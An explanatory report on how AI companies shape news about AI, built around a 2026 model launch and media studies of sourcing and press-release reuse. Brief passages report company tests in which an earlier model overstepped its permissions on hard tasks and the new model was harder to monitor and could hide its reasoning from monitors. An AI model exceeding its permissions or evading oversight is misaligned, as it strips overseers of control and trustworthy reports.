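# How AI companies influence news coverage of AI capabilities and risk

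## How does a company announcement become AI news?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply much of what journalists know about them. A company decides when to announce a model, which test results to publish, who may try it early and which executives take questions. Editors and reporters decide whether to run a story, whom else to call and how much of the company's account to accept. Reporters who cover politics, medicine or finance also depend on sources with something to gain, and scholars of journalism have argued for decades about how much power that gives the source. Checking a source's claims is harder with AI because most reporters cannot use the product on announcement day, and the biggest claims about it (that it matches human intelligence, or that it could do catastrophic harm) would be hard to check even if they could.

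Critics of AI coverage complain both that the press repeats industry hype and that it is hostile to AI and obsessed with catastrophe. Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, described both complaints in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Many technologists, he wrote, complain in private about negativity and "killer robots", and the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has criticised an "AI panic" in which journalists play up the risk of human extinction and neglect present harms such as discrimination. Nielsen mostly agreed with the first complaint, writing that reporters tend to follow industry sources and take their claims at face value. But most of the studies supporting his view predate the boom in generative AI, and *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) describes a cautionary bias in North American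 news.

### One launch, stage by stage

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The public announcement began with a launch post on the company's blog, which, like a press release, gives reporters text to use. *GPT-6 Astra* introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that the model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI chose the tests and comparisons. It reported scores of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. It also described its own new test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will overstep its permissions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

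On the same day, OpenAI issued a system card, a developer's report on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than seventy pages long and includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by the outside testing group Apollo Research. A reporter can compare the card with the post that day and call the outside evaluators, but cannot repeat company tests that use internal tasks. For example, OpenAI reported in a safety summary that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A reporter can only report that number as given or leave it out. Companies also sometimes release a model without a card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke Google's public commitments.

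Some reporters knew about the Astra launch before the public did. Companies often brief selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), a story on the trade site VentureBeat, mentions a closed press briefing earlier that day and launch materials that OpenAI had provided in advance. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), on the news site Axios, also quotes from a briefing with reporters. The two stories went up seven seconds apart, at 11 a.m. San Francisco time. Neither mentions an embargo, but the timing is hard to explain without one.

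The company decides whom to invite to a briefing, how much notice to give them and who will speak. Reporters decide whether to accept the terms and what to ask, knowing that the company can leave them off the next list. Reporting that depends on interviews, briefings or early products that the subject can withhold is called access journalism. In the few hours available, reporters can mostly check only whether the company's statements agree with one another. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the Astra briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Matt Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*,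 noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

Axios and VentureBeat both put Brockman's parting line in the headline, but their reporters added caveats in the articles. Fried wrote in a "reality check" that it remained to be seen whether Astra could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors. Franzen explained in a section of his article why the ARC-AGI-3 score was not straightforwardly comparable with other models' scores. Almost no reporter could try Astra, because OpenAI had opened it only to a limited set of organisations. Ben Schoon (2026) told readers in the headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'* that they could not use it yet. Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 monthly plans began to get access a day later, according to Zac Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade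 to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

Some checks require no access. On the evening of the launch, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) compared Brockman's account with the public rules. The American pre-release review he cited is voluntary and does not amount to clearance, and Europe has no pre-release check.

Reporters could also check the puzzle-game score. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published its own result the same day. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the model each puzzle and carries its notes forward. The 99.9% came from a run with OpenAI's harness. A reporter who published at 11 a.m. may not have had the lower figure, but it was available to anyone writing the next morning. Three days after launch, Constantin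 (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, compared the two numbers and reported that five metrics had been revised since the launch. (Franzen's first-day story has 98.6% for the test on which OpenAI's post has 99.9%.) The comparison corrected the emphasis more than it exposed anything hidden, since OpenAI had already defended its setup publicly. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a July article about the earlier Sol model, OpenAI argued that an agent does best when it remembers what it has done, and that the standard harness discarded reasoning the model would keep in ordinary use. Reasonable people can prefer either number, but readers who saw only one did not know there was another to consider.

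Other outlets then repeat the first stories. Traditionally, a news agency such as Reuters sells its stories to subscribers, who may run them almost unchanged. Websites summarise stories and link to them. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) repeated the Axios story, including its headline, within hours. Brendan Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), a short evening item for Semafor, combined OpenAI's statements with links to the Financial Times, CNBC and Bloomberg. Two days after the launch, Sina's *GPT-6发布，OpenAI总裁布罗克曼自信放话“欢迎来到AGI时代”* (2026) gave Chinese readers Brockman's line by carrying the technology site IT Home's account of Business Insider's report on the press call. An editor at this stage decides only whether to carry the item and how much of it to keep, and the one practical check is to read the original.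 This repetition also increases the number of articles without adding reporting, which makes article counts a less reliable measure of coverage.

Commentators can respond at once because they don't need a company's invitation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) the same day. He found the model impressive, disputed that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI, and complained that "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not". Like other sceptics without early access, he had to rely on other people's reports.

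Follow-up reporting takes longer, and newsrooms alone decide whether to do it. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, thinks they mostly decide against it. In *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, an article from the American site Straight Arrow News, she listed the questions that reporters drop when the next launch arrives: whether the product worked, whether people adopted it, and whether it solved a problem. Her view is an experienced observer's impression and isn't based on a count of news stories.

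### Why newsrooms take the material

The communication scholar Oscar Gandy gave the standard explanation in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982). Gathering news costs money, and a source that supplies ready-made material (text, figures, video, a phone interview with an executive) makes its story cheaper to produce than the alternatives. Gandy called such material an information subsidy. The source does not have to persuade the editor of anything. An editor with one free reporter and an afternoon can get a launch story out of a briefing, whereas a story about how a hundred firms fared with last year's model would take weeks. Over time, this leads to more coverage of the stories that are cheaper to produce.

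The easiest way to turn a company announcement into news is to publish its wording or claims with little or no added reporting. Scholars of journalism call this press-release reuse, or churnalism. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models "deliver better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) used those words in its opening sentence and carried the label "Source: Open AI". The article attributes the claims to OpenAI, but readers can't tell from the attribution whether anyone checked them.

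The subsidy most helps newsrooms that are short of people and time. Porto told SAN that newsrooms cannot keep up with the pace of AI releases, that a story can lose value if it runs even a day late, and that the economics of the business leave little for deeper work. A small outlet with no AI specialist gains more from a clear company summary than a large outlet that has its own testers.

Access from the company becomes even more valuable to reporters when a model is unreleased. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026) described the old routine, in which a company announced a model, opened it to developers or subscribers, and then widened access. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to start by releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that concern over capabilities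 had kept a leading lab's best model from general release. A reporter who distrusts a company's account can normally buy a subscription and test the product, but no newsroom, large or small, can buy access to a restricted model.

The information a company supplies to reporters is not necessarily false or flattering. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. That admission also made a critical story easier to report, and Fried used it on the first day.

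### Influence over what?

People who say that AI companies influence the news can mean three different things.

Companies may affect which stories run. This matters because of agenda-setting, the effect of news attention on which issues people or politicians consider important. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Agenda Setting Theory* explains that the idea rests on the assumption that most people learn about most issues only through the news. If so, a company that can fill a week's technology pages has some influence over what the public thinks about, whatever the articles conclude. Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their models in the week of the Astra launch.

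Or they may mean that companies affect which sources journalists use. Source concentration is the degree to which the people quoted or relied on come from one sector or a few organisations. Fried's story quotes only people from OpenAI, namely Brockman, the research executive Amelia Glaese and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. One story written to a deadline proves little, and it would take larger samples to show whether it is typical.

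The most serious charge is that companies affect what stories conclude. Much of this happens through framing, which means selecting some aspects of a subject so that a particular interpretation comes to mind. Ian Carlos Campbell's Engadget story, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* (2026), led with the superlative and attributed it to the company. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* treated the same launch as a story about danger, describing the model under the headline as "capable of hiding its reasoning from internal monitors". Fried reported a milder account from OpenAI, which said that Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

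A company can have one kind of influence on a story without the others. OpenAI prompted Constantin's first-day story but had no say in its point about voluntary review. It supplied every source quoted in Fried's story, which still reported the monitoring problem. The Android Central story doesn't fully fit either complaint about the press. It is alarming, as those who see a hostile press would predict, but the alarm began with OpenAI, which had classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Because companies can lead frightening coverage too, readers can't tell from tone alone who shaped a story.

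### What would have happened otherwise?

A company influenced coverage if the coverage would have been different had the company acted differently. Most of the difficulty in studying this influence is that nobody can observe what the coverage would otherwise have been. Astra led the technology news on 3 September. OpenAI had also just released a model that, by the company's own assessment, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. Editors would have wanted that story even if the company had announced it in a single paragraph with no briefing.

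Research on public health has the same problem. Rim, Ha and Kiousis (2014) compared public relations material from a US government website with national newspapers and opinion polls during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. Newspapers covered the disease more when officials gave it more attention and when they emphasized its severity. The officials may have influenced the press, but a spreading virus gives officials and reporters the same reason to write more, so this correlation would appear even if no journalist had read a release.

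Content analysis, the systematic coding of a defined sample of texts to count features such as source type or tone, can show that many stories follow company announcements, but on its own it cannot show how many of those stories would have run anyway. Better evidence comes from comparisons that hold the event constant, either by comparing coverage of the same launch in outlets with and without early access, or by comparing coverage of similar announcements with and without a press release. Distinctive wording can also reveal a company's influence. Two newsrooms did not independently arrive at "Welcome to the AGI era", so the wording in their headlines certainly came from Brockman. The headlines do not show whether the launch would have received less space, or gentler questions, without that line.

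The same test applies to the industry's critics. When a campaign group warns of disaster and the warning reaches front pages, the group may have changed the coverage, or editors may already have been worried that week.

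## Whose voices fill AI coverage?

Fried's first-day story on GPT-6 Astra quoted only people from OpenAI. To see how typical this is, researchers have counted sources in larger samples of AI coverage from several countries. People from business have a larger share than scientists in all of these counts, but the lead ranges from more than forty percentage points in Indonesia to a quarter of a point in Germany. Some of that variation is probably due to differences between newsrooms, but much of it comes from what the researchers chose to count and whom they classed as "business".

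### Where business leads clearly

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the best-known count of sources in AI coverage, examined eight months of articles from six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles had a new industry product, announcement or initiative as their news peg, the event that gives an editor a reason to run the story now. Of the unique sources, 33% came from industry and 17% from universities, and industry sources outnumbered government ones by about six to one. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles.

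"Industry" is used broadly here, and the products included smartphones, running shoes and sex robots with AI in them. The 60% therefore measures how often a commercial event prompted a story, not how often a few AI labs did. Industry sources were the largest group, but at a third of the total they were well short of a majority. The case for calling the debate "industry-led" rests less on their share than on what prompted the stories, and on the finding that outlets regularly presented AI products as solutions to public problems without mentioning the disputes about their effects.

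The highest figure for business comes from a single newspaper. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. She found that 67% of the people quoted and 61% of those mentioned worked in commercial technology, while 3.5% of those mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles or people, or report any test of whether a second coder would have sorted the people the same way. One article reported a judge's dismissal of a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against a group that researches online hate, and a technology company will naturally be prominent in a story about its own lawsuit. Barakat thinks the pattern probably extends to other mainstream outlets, but three months of one paper can't show that. Her employer, The Maybe, works on the politics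 of technology and wants journalists to cite a wider range of people, so it has an interest in the result.

*Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (Tuasikal, 2024) modelled its analysis of five large Indonesian news sites on the British study. The sample was 777 articles from the first half of 2024, with 1,025 unique sources. Of those sources, 55.6% came from business, 16.39% from government and 13% from universities. The AI industry was the subject of 58.9% of the articles, while 23.5% were about effects on society and work and 16.2% were about misuse and regulation.

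Tuasikal concludes that the sites let promotional messages pass as journalism. That may well be true, but counting sources can't establish it, because the count shows who spoke, not how the reporter treated their statements. Indonesia also had unusual business news that year, when President Joko Widodo met the chief executives of Microsoft and Apple to discuss investment and data centres. Any newsroom would have covered those meetings.

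### Near-ties in Germany and Austria

The most detailed count comes from Germany and is much less one-sided. In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) studied 905 articles about text-generating AI, published in ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 1 April 2024. Software extracted personal names, and a coder then classified by hand everyone quoted, directly or indirectly, on language models. Of the 1,247 quoted actors, 375 (30.07%) came from companies and 372 (29.83%) from science. Politicians and officials made up 11.95%.

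Austrian news coverage shows a similar balance over a much longer period. For *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, Brantner and Saurwein (2021) coded 1,176 articles from a random sample of Austrian news about automation, robots, algorithms and AI from 1991 to 2018. They expected industry to be the most visible group of speakers, but reported that the evidence did not support this. Business people made 32.4% of the statements they counted, scientists and educators 30.7%, journalists 21.3%, civil society groups 8.8% and politicians 5.4%.

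These shares describe only a small part of the coverage. Brantner and Saurwein counted speakers in 296 statements, from 161 articles, that held someone responsible for a harm or for preventing one, so their count leaves out articles in which an executive makes big promises and nobody mentions a problem. Scientists and campaigners presumably make up a larger share of the speakers in arguments about blame than in product news, so the near-tie may make coverage look more balanced than it is. Only 15.1% of the 1,176 articles were mainly about AI, and more than half were about robots. The coding was unusually reliable, though. Every variable scored at least 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

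Somewhat surprisingly, the business people in their data mostly assigned responsibility to business. They did so in 66 of the 96 statements in which they assigned it to anyone, and 37 times they took it on themselves. An executive who says "this is our job" may be admitting a duty or suggesting that regulators can stay out of it, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

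The researchers counted different things, so we can't meaningfully average 33, 67, 55.6, 30 and 32 and conclude that business supplies a bit under half of the voices in AI news.

Suppose a newspaper runs three articles about AI. One contains four quotations from an executive and one from a professor. Another contains a single quotation from the same executive. The last has one quotation each from two other professors. The business share can then take four values:

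- Two of the three articles have a business source, which gives 67%. (Two of the three also have an academic source, so these shares can add up to more than 100%.)
- Five of the eight quotations are the executive's, which gives 63%.
- If each person counts once per article, there are five appearances, two of them by the executive, which gives 40%.
- If each person counts once in the whole sample, there are four people and only one is from business, which gives 25%.

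Real counts differ in the same way. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found business sources in 64.7% of 399 American newspaper articles. That is close to Barakat's 67%, but as Lüders and colleagues point out, the study's percentages add up to more than 100 because one article could count under several headings. Business had 258 entries, researchers 116, and other experts such as ethicists 94. Business therefore makes up 55% of the entries for these three groups, and the two expert groups together make up the other 45%. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), the press release for the British study, also confused the two measures, reporting a third of sources as a third of articles.

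Some people are also quoted far more often than others. The 1,247 actors in the German study are appearances by 860 different people. Most appeared once, but the 145 quoted in more than one article account for 532 appearances, or 43% of the total. Musk appeared 33 times and OpenAI's Sam Altman 32. A count of unique individuals would have given each of them the same weight as a professor quoted once.

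Researchers must also decide whether to count journalists as speakers. Brantner and Saurwein included them. Excluding them would raise the business share in Austria from 32.4% to 41%, but it would also raise the science share to 39%.

| Study | Coverage | What the percentages count | Business | Science or universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen | UK, six outlets, eight months | Articles, by news peg | Nearly 60% | – |
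| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen | Same articles | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| Chuan, Tsai and Cho | US newspapers, 399 articles, 2009–2018 | Articles with such a source | 64.7% | 29.1% |
| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | People quoted (total not given) | 67% | Not given separately |
| Tuasikal | Indonesia, five sites, 777 articles, January–June 2024 | 1,025 unique sources | 55.6% | 13% |
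| Lüders and colleagues | Germany, ten titles, 905 articles, November 2022–April 2024 | 1,247 appearances by quoted people | 30.07% | 29.83% |
| Brantner and Saurwein | Austria, 1,176 articles, 1991–2018 | 296 statements about responsibility | 32.4% | 30.7% |

Even studies that count the same unit may define "business" differently. Barakat counted people in commercial technology, while Lüders and colleagues counted everyone from a for-profit organisation, including firms that only use AI. They therefore put the head of a company that had just started using ChatGPT in the same category as Altman. From July to September 2023, more than half of the business people in their sample spoke as users of the technology or as people affected by it.

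Grouping all businesses together is a serious problem for judging how much AI companies shape the news, because the business share includes other kinds of companies. The German data allow a rough estimate of the AI-company share. About 241 of the 1,247 appearances, or 19%, were by people from AI or software companies that build the technology, compared with 30% for business as a whole.

All of these samples end by June 2024, even those in studies published later. Nobody has yet published a comparable count for launches like Astra's, where reporters could also call outside evaluators.

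### Builders, explainers and evaluators

Because a person's employer is a poor guide to what that person knows, Lüders and colleagues also sorted the quoted people by type of expertise, using a scheme from the sociology of knowledge. Performative experts can build AI applications but may not be able to explain in detail why the systems work. Epistemic experts study how the technology works and what its limits are. Evaluating experts assess its consequences from the perspective of fields such as law, ethics or psychology. The scheme also includes specialist journalists, politicians, and "people concerned", who use AI or feel its effects without specialist knowledge of it.

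Builders were by far the most common experts, with 301 appearances. Evaluators made 182 and the scientists who explain how AI works made 150, a difference that could be due to chance. Four fifths of the builders came from companies. About half of the evaluators were scientists, and the rest included the head of a German consumer organisation and the novelist John Grisham.

Business and science were nearly tied overall, but many of the scientists in German newspapers were talking about what AI might do to schools or the law. On the more basic question of what the systems can and cannot do, readers heard from the people who make them about twice as often as from scientists who study them. The study describes this as a shortage of independent assessments of how the technology works, which seems a fair reading.

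The coding method biases the result somewhat. The coder first checked whether a person had said anything about language models, then whether the article called the person an expert or, failing that, whether the person offered more than inside information. After that, working for an AI company could be enough to classify the person as a builder. In one example from the study, Altman warned that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" but good enough at some things to give a misleading impression of greatness. He counts as a builder because his company develops AI, although he was speaking as an executive and playing down his product. To some extent, then, the finding that newspapers quote many builders repeats the finding that they quote many people from AI companies.

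The reliability figures are another reason for caution. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. The expertise category scored 0.67 and 0.90 in two earlier trials but fell below 0.8 in the final test, and the paper says it permits only tentative conclusions. One person did the main coding. The database also lacked the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, two of the country's most influential newspapers, and including them could have moved the result in either direction. Still, it would take a lot of miscoding to close a gap of 301 to 150.

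The mix of people quoted changed over time, and critics of the industry may have contributed. Users without special expertise dominated the early months. In April 2023, builders (35.1% of those quoted) and evaluators (18.3%) both overtook them, just after an open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The researchers think the letter may have set off the change, which did not last. Evaluators then became the largest expert group from July to September without any event the researchers could identify, so the April timing might be a coincidence.

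### Academics with company ties

All of these counts treat "business" and "science" as separate groups. In AI they overlap a great deal, because companies have hired many of the field's leading academics and often let them keep a university post.

Lüders and colleagues tested how much this matters. Of their 372 scientists, 54 did research for organisations with interests of their own, such as Google DeepMind. Counting those 54 as business gives business 34.40% of appearances and independent science 25.50%, and makes the gap statistically significant, which it was not before. The researchers warn that some of the 54 may have worked for organisations other than companies. Reclassifying these 54 of the 1,247 appearances changed the paper's conclusion. An earlier version, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, stated that the results did not support the fear of an industry-led debate. The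 published version, which includes the new comparison, calls that fear "only partially supported".

The effect is far larger among the most prominent academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* searched 114 major news outlets from 1980 to September 2019 for the names of AI scholars with university email addresses, covering the 150 most cited in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the news mentions. Academic prominence doesn't explain this, since they had 18.3% of the academic citations, and the researchers found no statistical relation between a scholar's citations and news mentions. In the researchers' model, an industry affiliation was associated with about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States.

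Those multipliers are less reliable than they look, and the researchers say the model is highly uncertain. Most of the scholars (61.7% in Britain, 56% in the United States) had no mentions at all, while twelve people received 64.1% of all mentions. Nine of the twelve had strong industry ties, so the main result depends heavily on a few famous people. The study also counted mentions, not quotations. A professor who also runs a company's research laboratory will get some mentions from company news that any reporter would have to cover.

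It is also unclear whether company affiliation causes the attention. Technology companies have press offices that most universities can't match, and one British journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But companies also like to hire people who are already well known, so fame may lead to the job. The researchers offer both explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them because they compared different scholars rather than following the same scholars before and after a move to industry.

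Newsroom habits can then enlarge a source's small initial advantage. One journalist told the researchers that reporters who find somebody with "a plausible manner" tend to stick with that person for too long. Others admitted reusing quotations from press releases or other outlets' stories, so one appearance leads to several more.

Social media research shows a weaker version of the pattern. *Industry influence in high-profile social media research* found that papers with ties to social media companies received roughly twice the news coverage of independent papers. But they also received about twice the citations, so journalists may only have been following other scientists' attention. The AI scholars' mentions had no such relation to their citations.

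Some people are hard to categorise. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, summarised a study of Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021 in which the name of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and the founder of the Montreal institute Mila, appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-cited critical voice was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. They place Bengio among the experts who advocate developing and deploying AI, but note that he also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and warned that AI could destabilise democracy. Researchers who classified sources by employer would count him as an academic in both roles, while those who classified by attitude would have to move him from advocate to critic, which would make AI coverage look more critical even if reporters had quoted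 no one new.

### How a controversy cools down

Source counts record who speaks, while *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) focuses more on arguments that never start or that stop early. It asks why Canada's national press usually failed to convey disputes about AI that were easy to find in research and policy debates. "Freezing out" refers to the processes that cool such disputes down. The researchers interviewed journalists working in French and English, and analysed five major newspapers using topic modelling, in which software groups articles by the words they share.

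In their account, routine work shapes the coverage, and nobody has to suppress anything. *Entraîner l'actualité*, the long report on the same project by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, found nearly 45% of French-language AI coverage in the business pages, so investment, trade and public funding become the usual subjects. Reporters who need an expert call one of a few celebrated computer scientists, many of whom also found companies, lead institutes or help distribute public research money. The federal government, which had committed more than a billion dollars to AI, wants its strategy to succeed. Newspapers do cover controversies, such as those over the facial recognition company Clearview AI or the plans of Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, for a district of Toronto, but only for a while.

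This is a plausible description of how coverage can favour an industry without anyone intending it, and the 14 interviews give it some support, but it is weaker as an explanation. Most controversies fade from the news quickly, and without a comparison with another technology it is hard to say whether AI disputes in Canada faded faster than usual. A billion dollars of public money is also a legitimate business story. The influence described here belongs to a network of ministries, universities and firms, and the government may matter more than the companies. The study also ends in 2021, before ChatGPT led every newsroom desk to cover AI.

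French newspaper coverage fits the idea that the state and industry jointly influence AI news. *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* (Tsimpoukis, 2025) analysed 13,795 articles published in nine national papers between 2012 and mid-2022, and mapped which names appeared together. From 2016 to 2019, the map had four main clusters: large technology companies, French and European politicians, car makers, and defence and aerospace firms. A small fifth cluster contained a left-wing newspaper, a trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. The number of articles peaked in 2018, the year President Macron announced a national AI strategy.

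Tsimpoukis treats the prominence of these names as evidence that industry and government monopolise the discussion. But the method records every name in the text, whether or not the article quotes that person or organisation, so an exposé of Facebook adds Facebook to the results just as a friendly interview would. Half of the articles also come from *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, business papers that can be expected to mention companies often. The same study includes an example of critics setting the agenda. Risk became a theme in the French press in 2015, after Hawking, Musk and others signed an open letter about autonomous weapons.

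### When a company is the right source

None of these studies establishes what share of sources should come from business, and it is hard to see how one could. A journalist told the Canadian researchers that nobody is better placed to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". For some questions this is true, since only OpenAI can explain why it delayed a release, what it tested internally, or what it plans to charge. A reporter who accuses a company of something also owes it a chance to reply, so a run of critical stories can raise the industry's share of sources.

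The argument fails for questions on which other people know as much and have less to gain, such as whether a benchmark measures anything useful, whether a product will replace workers, and whether a new law is needed. On these questions, Barakat's reading of the New York Times is more troubling than her percentages. She found that the newspaper's "experts" on what a technology could do were typically industry insiders, while people from outside the industry appeared less often and typically as sceptics. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", but the newspaper had no equivalent label for experts from inside the industry. She gives examples but no count, so it is hard to know how common the pattern was.

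Lüders and colleagues find it plausible that industry's presence merely reflects where people develop the technology. But they add that scientists also feature prominently in coverage of biotechnology and nanotechnology, so the fact that a technology is still developing is not enough to make companies prominent. They recommend studying speakers and topics together. For AI, that would mean checking, for each claim about what a system can do or how dangerous it is, whether the article also quotes someone independent who could judge it. A launch story quoting two OpenAI executives and one evaluator from the UK AI Security Institute would count as 67% industry, the same as Barakat's figure. Readers could easily learn more from it than from a story quoting one executive and two professors who had never used the model.

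## How much news is taken from press releases, and does exaggeration come with it?

Researchers have to compare news articles with press releases to find out how much of the news comes from them, because counting the sources quoted in an article doesn't show where the rest of the text came from. A reporter can quote an independent professor and take everything else from a company's launch post.

### Measuring overlap

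The usual method is to cut both texts into short, overlapping runs of words and count the matches:

*overlap = word sequences in the article that also appear in the release ÷ all word sequences in the article*

The measured overlap between a news story and a press release depends on the length of the word sequences compared. Suppose a company's release reads "The new model solves hard problems faster than any previous system", and a news story reads "The new model solves hard problems faster than its rivals, the company said". The story's 13 words make nine five-word sequences, from "the new model solves hard" to "its rivals the company said". The first four also appear in the release, so the overlap is 4/9, or 44%. With seven-word sequences, the story has seven and shares two, so the overlap falls to 29%.

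Nicholls (2019), in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, tried matching both short and long word sequences on a large collection of news. Short sequences produce false matches because reporters independently use the same stock phrases, while long ones miss copied text that an editor has touched up. With ten-word sequences, changing one word in every ten is enough to hide the copying completely. Nicholls recommends ignoring any article with an overlap of up to 5% on seven-word sequences, since matches at that level were mostly coincidence or a shared quotation.

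Now suppose the reporter writes "The firm's latest system gets through difficult tasks more quickly than earlier ones". The overlap with the release is zero, but the claim is the same and nobody has checked it. The formula also misses borrowed framing. A reporter using their own words may still treat speed as the important thing about a model, because the release emphasized it, and never ask whether the answers are right. The formula can also overstate how much a story relies on a release, since a reporter who quotes three sentences from it to refute them will score higher than one who rewords the whole thing.

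Software that looks for similar sentences instead of identical ones catches some paraphrase but makes more mistakes. *Rewrite the News* (2026) used it to look for sentences that one news agency had taken from others, and found 8,432 matching pairs. Excluding pairs in which the supposed copy came out before the agency received the supposed original left 4,004, fewer than half. MacLaughlin, Wihbey and colleagues worked with journalism professors on a four-point scale for how far health news adapts the text of a press release (*Source Attribution*, 2020). This scale comes closer to measuring how much news is taken from releases, but it depends on human judgment.

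### A fifth of stories, or almost nothing

The best-known measurement comes from Cardiff University. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues examined 2,207 domestic news items from five national newspapers (the Guardian, Independent, Times, Telegraph and Daily Mail) and 402 from television and radio, all from two weeks in the spring of 2006. They searched for a press release, agency report or earlier story behind each item, then judged by hand how much the item depended on that material. Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) published the work in a journal as *A compromised Fourth Estate?*

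The researchers traced 10% of the newspaper items entirely to public relations (PR) material and another 9% mainly to it. A further 22% mixed PR material with other information. Another 13% looked like PR, but the researchers could not find the source, and they found no sign of PR in the remaining 46%. On television and radio, 17% of items came wholly or mainly from PR.

The study also found that 60% of newspaper items came wholly or mainly from "pre-packaged" sources, which include news agencies and other media as well as PR. Journalists write agency reports, so the 60% should not be cited as the share of news written by publicists. However, of the 259 items that came entirely from PR, 47% closely matched agency copy, which suggests that an agency had often rewritten the release first. A newspaper editor may then mistake the text for independent reporting.

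Businesses supplied 38% of the PR material in newspapers, more than any other source, while charities and campaign groups supplied 11%. Health coverage relied on PR the most, and the health editor of The Times told the researchers that "almost everything is recycled from another source".

In one of their examples, a Guardian story about a breast cancer drug drew largely on a press release from the drug's maker, Novartis, which already quoted researchers and cancer groups. The reporter added one outside expert. A count of sources could make such a story look varied even though the company had chosen most of the people quoted, and the source counts in AI coverage have the same limitation.

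The 19% figure probably understates PR activity, since a publicist who arranges an interview by phone leaves no text to find. But the study counts much more than promotion as PR, including police statements about crimes and a company's defence of itself in a hostile story, so an item can contain a lot of PR and still reflect badly on the company. The sample is also twenty years old and left out the newspapers' business sections, where much AI news now appears.

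Nicholls used the overlap formula and found almost no copying from press releases. He compared more than 160,000 articles from leading British and American news sites, published during a month in 2017, with news agency copy and with nearly 25,000 releases from PR Newswire, which distributes releases for companies. Agency copy made up 27.3% of the news text, and PR Newswire releases made up 0.05%.

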